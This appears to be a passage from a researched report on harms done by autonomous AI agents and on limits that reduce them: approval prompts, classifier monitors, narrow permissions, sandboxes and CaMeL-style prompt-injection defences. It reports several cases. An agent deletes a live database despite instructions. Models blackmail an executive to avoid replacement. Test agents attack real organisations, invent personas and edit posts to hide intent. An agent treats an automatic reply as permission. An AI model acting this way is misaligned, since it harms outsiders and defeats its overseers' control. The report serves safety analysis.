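The best-known loss in ordinary use happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, which sells programming tools. The agent could run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent confirmed it and replied that it couldn't be reversed, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

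Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate its agent's development databases from live ones. The loss was small and temporary, but ordinary deployers may learn more from it than from the Hugging Face breach. The agent had permission to delete the data and an instruction not to, like a refund agent whose $100 limit exists only in its prompt. It didn't need to escape from anything or discover a flaw. Filters that look for hacking wouldn't have helped, since deleting records is a normal database operation.

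### Experiments

Researchers had provoked harmful actions from agents before any of these incidents. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers by having each manage email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

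Critics called the scenario contrived, and it did leave the model one obvious way out. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. When the company had Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. Later Claude models did much better on tests like this, but they were also better at recognising them, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

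The agents in the 2025 study acted against the company to avoid replacement or to protect a goal that conflicted with its plans. The incidents of 2026 were different. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model was pursuing its own goals. The models were trying to finish the tasks they had been given. The 2025 study was right that an agent may knowingly do something harmful, but it was a poor guide to the motive in these later incidents.

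The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found by accident that agents in a hacking test had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026, in which each agent had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

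In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people and used them to press one volunteer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

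A mistake in the prompt gave some of the agents reason to think the task had no permitted solution, but others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. Impossible tasks therefore seem to make this behaviour more likely without fully explaining it. The prompt also didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for, although according to OpenAI it named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

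AISI followed this with a deliberate test in which every target was simulated. It measured how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Help Net Security reports that, with the filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

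Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably hadn't come from a person. The two older models never asked. Asking for permission makes a system safer only if a person answers, so a deployer who took Astra's requests as a sign of caution could have been falsely reassured.

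OpenAI ranks the same two models the other way round. It simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true because the tasks were so different. AISI's headline figure also depends on how skilled a model is at carrying out attacks. If two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one always succeeds and the other succeeds a fifth of the time, they will score 30% and 6%. Skill is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is in a test. This is a problem for OpenAI's figure, as it was for Anthropic's tests, and AISI gives it as the main limitation of its own simulation.

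### How much of this comes from independence?

The published rates are hard to compare because each tester counted something different. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports another set of AISI tests in which every model sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal.

| Where | What the testers counted | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
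| AISI, live internet | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) |
| AISI, live internet | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% (1 of 35) |
| AISI, simulation | Completed supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| AISI, simulation | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI, cybersecurity tests | Attempted cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI, cybersecurity tests | The same | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
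| Anthropic's review | Break-in at a real organisation | All Claude models reviewed | 0.004% (6 of 141,006) |

The three rates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 3% to 12.6%. The five other models in AISI's live test had no incidents in 44 runs combined, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

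None of these figures gives a rate for ordinary customers, which would require counting both the harmful actions and the jobs that customers' agents ran. No developer appears to have published both counts. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Tests are likely to produce the worst cases, because testers set hacking tasks, turn off the filters and let the models run for a long time. Testers are also more likely to find out what happened, because they keep and read transcripts. Two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed a break-in, so some incidents elsewhere have probably gone unreported.

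Anthropic says the safeguards in its products would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and OpenAI says the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it re-examined. Both companies were assessing their own products after the fact. METR didn't investigate whether the safeguards would have worked, but thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

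Independence is also hard to separate from ability and access, because all three grew together. With the same permissions, an agent from 2026 can do more harm than one from 2025. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported on a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so a well-staffed company might fare better.

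A cleaner test would keep the model the same and change only its independence. OpenAI unintentionally came close to this by allowing ExploitGym agents different amounts of reasoning. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the noticeboard. This may be partly because longer runs gave agents more chances to find the noticeboard. If an agent has a 2% chance of finding it in any hour, it has a 38% chance of finding it within 24 hours, even if it never becomes more willing to break rules. Whether the cause is more chances or more willingness matters little to a deployer deciding how long an agent may run unattended.

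OpenAI also put a model into the harness that its customers use, with the usual instructions about staying within bounds. In preliminary tests, this could cut the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. The harness and the instructions changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped, but it suggests that a deployer can greatly reduce harm while still letting the agent choose its own steps.

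Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. In AISI's live test, all seven models had open internet access and no approval prompts, but only two acted against outsiders. Using a newer model does not solve the problem either. Anthropic's newest model was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target, but in AISI's simulation, the newest OpenAI model behaved worst.

A fixed workflow couldn't have caused any of the break-ins, because no programmer had written a step for breaking into Hugging Face. But nobody appears to have measured how much harm a partial reduction in independence prevents. The investigations also don't establish how the behaviour arose. METR, whose six days at OpenAI didn't cover that question, wants outside researchers to be able to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

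### Harm from systems that only advise

Defenders of independence can fairly reply that bounded systems do harm too. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 doctors described a man who, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, which is toxic. He spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't check what ChatGPT had told him.

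The most serious allegations also concern chatbots that took no action outside the conversation. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that months of conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

In each of these cases, a person decided whether to act on the system's output, as bounded use requires. How much that person helps depends on how many errors they catch. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and its user catches 90% of the errors, errors get through in 0.5% of cases. If the user catches only 20%, they get through in 4%, close to the 5% expected if the system acted alone. Users ask a chatbot about law or medicine largely because they don't know the answer, so they are often poor at catching its mistakes.

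Fixed rules can do damage on a larger scale than any of the agents described here. Robodebt, an Australian government programme that operated from 2015 to 2019, used no language model and ran exactly as instructed. It estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. The estimate was wrong for anyone who had worked only part of the year, but the system sent out repayment demands with little human checking. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

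These cases show that bounding a system isn't enough to make it safe, but they don't show that agents are no worse. Far more people use chatbots than autonomous agents, so a fair comparison would need the harm per job for each. The victims also differed in how far they could protect themselves. The lawyers and the man with the bromide had chosen to consult a chatbot and could have checked its answer. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse it. Robodebt's victims hadn't chosen the system either, but they at least received a letter they could dispute.

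## Which limits make agents safer, and what do they cost?

Robodebt's victims could object only after the system had acted. An approval prompt lets a person stop an action beforehand, but it helps only if that person reads it.

### Approving every action

In its manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users approve without checking, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved them too. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests.

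Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its automatic check.

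| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the check. They also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

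The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own database is at risk, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate in real work. The study also put only one dangerous command in each session, and people are bad at watching for rare events. That rarity is realistic, because a clerk who approves refunds also sees few bad ones, though he may still be blamed for one he misses.

Permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without an automatic check, those users would often let the agent act unchecked.

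### Letting a program approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the replacement. File searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Everything riskier goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that is designed to block too much. If the filter blocks an action, the classifier evaluates it again with written reasoning.

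The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approving, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

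Anthropic tested the full process on 10,000 real actions by its employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR" (pull request), for instance, isn't approval to overwrite the project's history.

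At those rates, if one action in a thousand is dangerous, the check blocks about five in every thousand, four of them harmless. A deployer could make better use of human attention by sending only those five to a person, who would then have time to read them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who built something similar before auto mode existed. His program approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

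Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The rates apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an average session in either mode.

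Anthropic also claims that people using auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic sells the product and doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the difference may exist because keen developers switched to auto mode first. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests are a poor measure of finished software. In an outside test arranged by Anthropic, Apollo Research found that the check missed 12% of synthetic attacks before improvements and 7% after.

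Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but scripted runs and a configuration for American health-privacy law still started in manual mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

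Its customers seem to agree. In Vorwerck's interviews, three of them keep tighter control over actions that are hard to undo. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each action when he works on live infrastructure. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The seller chose these success stories, but the exceptions are informative because they run against its sales pitch.

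### Narrow permissions

A permission limit blocks an action entirely, so it works even when nobody is paying attention. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than its user, and less wherever possible. It also recommends replacing general tools with narrow ones. For instance, a standard file-search command can run other programs on the files it finds, so the paper recommends giving the agent a tool that can only search.

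Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting records, and an agent whose job is to investigate or advise loses little by it. But read-only access doesn't keep the records secret, because an agent that can also send email can send out what it has read.

A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds, so the shop also needs a cap on the daily total. If it normally refunds $4,000 a day, a $6,000 cap limits the damage to $6,000 before a person checks, but some customers will have to wait for their refunds on unusually busy days.

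Making actions reversible gives people time to find mistakes. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours, move deleted records to an archive, or let the agent prepare changes on a copy of the database. These measures use extra storage and cause delays. They also need a person or an automatic test to find the mistake in time.

A sandbox limits the damage to systems inside it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a sandbox would not reduce the usefulness of a database agent that writes analysis code, although the agent could still reveal private data in its charts. They expect a coding agent to become significantly less useful if it may consult only trusted documentation. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Even so, it recommended using one alongside auto mode in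 March, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

That dependence on configuration makes a faulty sandbox dangerous. People who believe nothing can get out remove other limits, as OpenAI and AISI did when they switched off hacking filters for their tests. Suppose an agent with approval prompts causes an expected $1 of harm per job. Without prompts, it causes none in a sealed sandbox and $20 in a leaky one. The sandbox is the worse choice if the chance of a leak exceeds 5%. A deployer can reduce that chance by testing whether the outside can be reached from inside the sandbox before starting the agent, and again whenever anyone adds a connection.

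Permissions also can't enforce every rule. Users of Claude Code often write security rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads but may not follow. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of those rules the product's built-in controls could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%, and human labels suggest the true share is lower. A permission can block a command or a file path, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains.

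### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

An agent with few tools can still misuse them if it reads a hostile email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees against prompt injection while they depend on current language models. They propose restricting the system around the model so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action.

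One method is to have the agent fix its plan before it reads any outside data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to two steps: reading today's entries and emailing them to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can still corrupt the contents of the email, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

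The paper's other designs restrict the flow of text in different ways:

- The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. Hostile text in those results can't affect it, but it can't respond to anything it finds either.
- A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns only a yes or no, such as whether a file is an invoice. A hostile file can at worst get itself counted as one.
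- The system deletes the customer's message once it has turned it into a database query, so the message can't influence the wording of the reply.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the fixed plan furthest. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program for the job. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can apply a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone not entitled to see it. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new branch.

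*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger loss of performance. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents that cooperated on 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and made 949 attack attempts on each model, with and without CaMeL on every agent.

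| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |

Across the five models in the study, including a small one, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, so its task scores cover only the 45 it didn't refuse.

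The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent had included untrusted text in its instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made agents send instructions and data to each other separately. No attack succeeded after that change, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the program had to be written before anyone had seen the data. Sometimes only the results of a search show that another step is needed. An ordinary agent loop can add that step, but CaMeL can't unless the program already has a branch for it. In some cases an agent received data for the wrong dates and used it anyway. Stronger models write programs that anticipate more, which probably explains why they generally lose less. The pattern isn't fully consistent, though. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about five points and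 Fable 5's by about 21.

The table also shows that CaMeL lowers scores least on the models that seem to benefit least from it. GPT-5.5's score fell 13 points, although attacks on it were already failing without CaMeL. In a test by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic commissioned, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with no added safeguards, and none succeeded in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded even with OpenAI's automatic review. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model.

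Even a very low success rate becomes a substantial risk over many attempts, however. If each attempt has a 0.09% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a thousand has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL is therefore easiest to justify where strangers can send the agent unlimited text and a single successful attack would do serious damage.

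### Stopping to ask

A perfectly secure agent can still do the wrong job because its user left something out. It could ask, but each question interrupts someone. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking helps. They created 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two details, such as a file name or a threshold, from tasks in three benchmarks. They then ran agents with and without a simulated user who knew the missing details.

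Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the original version of all 100 tasks that use a wide range of software tools at least once in three attempts. When details were missing, it solved 47% of the tasks, which rose to 78% when it could ask for them. Asking helped much less on office tasks, where no model gained more than about seven percentage points.

Models differed in how well they chose their questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the software-tool tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On code repairs, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points. A vague instruction can do more damage than a missing one, because an agent told to use "the file" often picks one confidently but may ask if the instruction is missing altogether.

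Pu and colleagues also changed how costly an interruption seemed, by telling Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user.

| What the instructions told the model about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
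| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The early questions were worth far more than the late ones. One point across 300 runs equals three tasks' worth of work, so the 124 questions to the busy user gained about 50 tasks' worth, or 0.4 each. Going from 186 questions to 266 gained about seven, or less than 0.1 each. If a task is worth $40 and an interruption costs $5, each of the 124 questions returns about $16, while each of the 80 extra questions returns about $3.50, which is less than the interruption costs. The small differences between the last three rows could be chance, but falling returns are to be expected.

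The general rule is to ask when

$$(p_1 - p_0)(V + L) > k$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of doing the job correctly without and with the answer, $V$ is the value of a correct job, $L$ is the loss from a wrong one, and $k$ is the cost of the interruption. The study didn't measure $k$, and its simulated user answered at once from a complete description of the task. A real supervisor may take an hour or not know the answer. The models are also about a year old, so newer ones may choose their questions better.

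### Limits for the refund agent

Suppose the online shop's agent loop, design (c), handles 100 complaints a day with ten tool calls each. A clerk who spends 30 seconds approving each call needs more than eight hours a day. Handling the complaints by hand, at five minutes each, would take the same time, so approving every call eliminates the labour saving.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the shop gives up |
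|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only this customer's records | Leaks and refunds involving other customers | Almost nothing |
| Refunds go only to the original card, once per item, up to the price paid | Payments to strangers and oversized refunds | Almost nothing |
| A daily cap on all refunds | The same error repeated hundreds of times | Some delay on busy days |
| A 24-hour hold on refunds | Losses from errors that somebody finds within a day | A day of the customer's time |
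| The agent asks the customer which order she means | Refunds for the wrong item | One extra message |
| An automatic check on payments and emails | Many actions outside the agent's task | A small fee and a few wrong refusals |
| A plan fixed before the agent reads the message | Extra steps added by hostile text | Most solutions that nobody foresaw |
| A clerk approves every call | Whatever the clerk notices | The whole saving in labour |

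The limits in the first five rows still let the agent find solutions that nobody specified, such as offering another model when the blender has sold out. The agent's questions cause unusually little disruption here because they go to a customer who is already in the conversation, rather than to someone at the shop.

A fixed plan limits this system more than it would limit an office assistant. CaMeL writes its program from a trusted request, but here the request comes in a customer's message, which the shop can't trust. The program would have to be ready before the agent read that message, with a branch for every kind of complaint, which is close to design (b), the fixed workflow. A shop that gets mostly simple requests might accept this, but it would give up the main reason for using an agent.

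Whether a clerk should approve an action depends on whether the shop can undo it. Suppose 2% of proposed actions are wrong, a review costs $2, and an attentive clerk catches 80% of the errors. Review is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $125. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the threshold rises to about $735. An $80 refund isn't worth reviewing in either case. A $400 payment that the shop can't recover is worth reviewing if the clerk is attentive, but not if he approves actions without checking them carefully. If the same payment is held for 24 hours and cancelling it costs $5, reviewing it individually isn't worthwhile even with an attentive clerk, provided that something else catches the error in time.

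Asking a question is also worth more when a mistake can't be reversed. Suppose an agent is 95% sure which order a customer means, and asking a clerk costs $2. A correct refund is worth $5 to the shop. If a wrong refund costs $5 to reverse, asking is worth only 50 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the shop can't recover the $80 it refunded by mistake, asking is worth $4.25, so the agent should ask.

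Some harm can't be reversed. If the agent emails one customer's home address to another, the shop can't retrieve it, and the person harmed had no say in how the shop set up its agent. Holding every email for a day would prevent some of these leaks but would make the conversation useless. Restricting the agent to the records of the customer it is serving prevents the leak without delaying replies.
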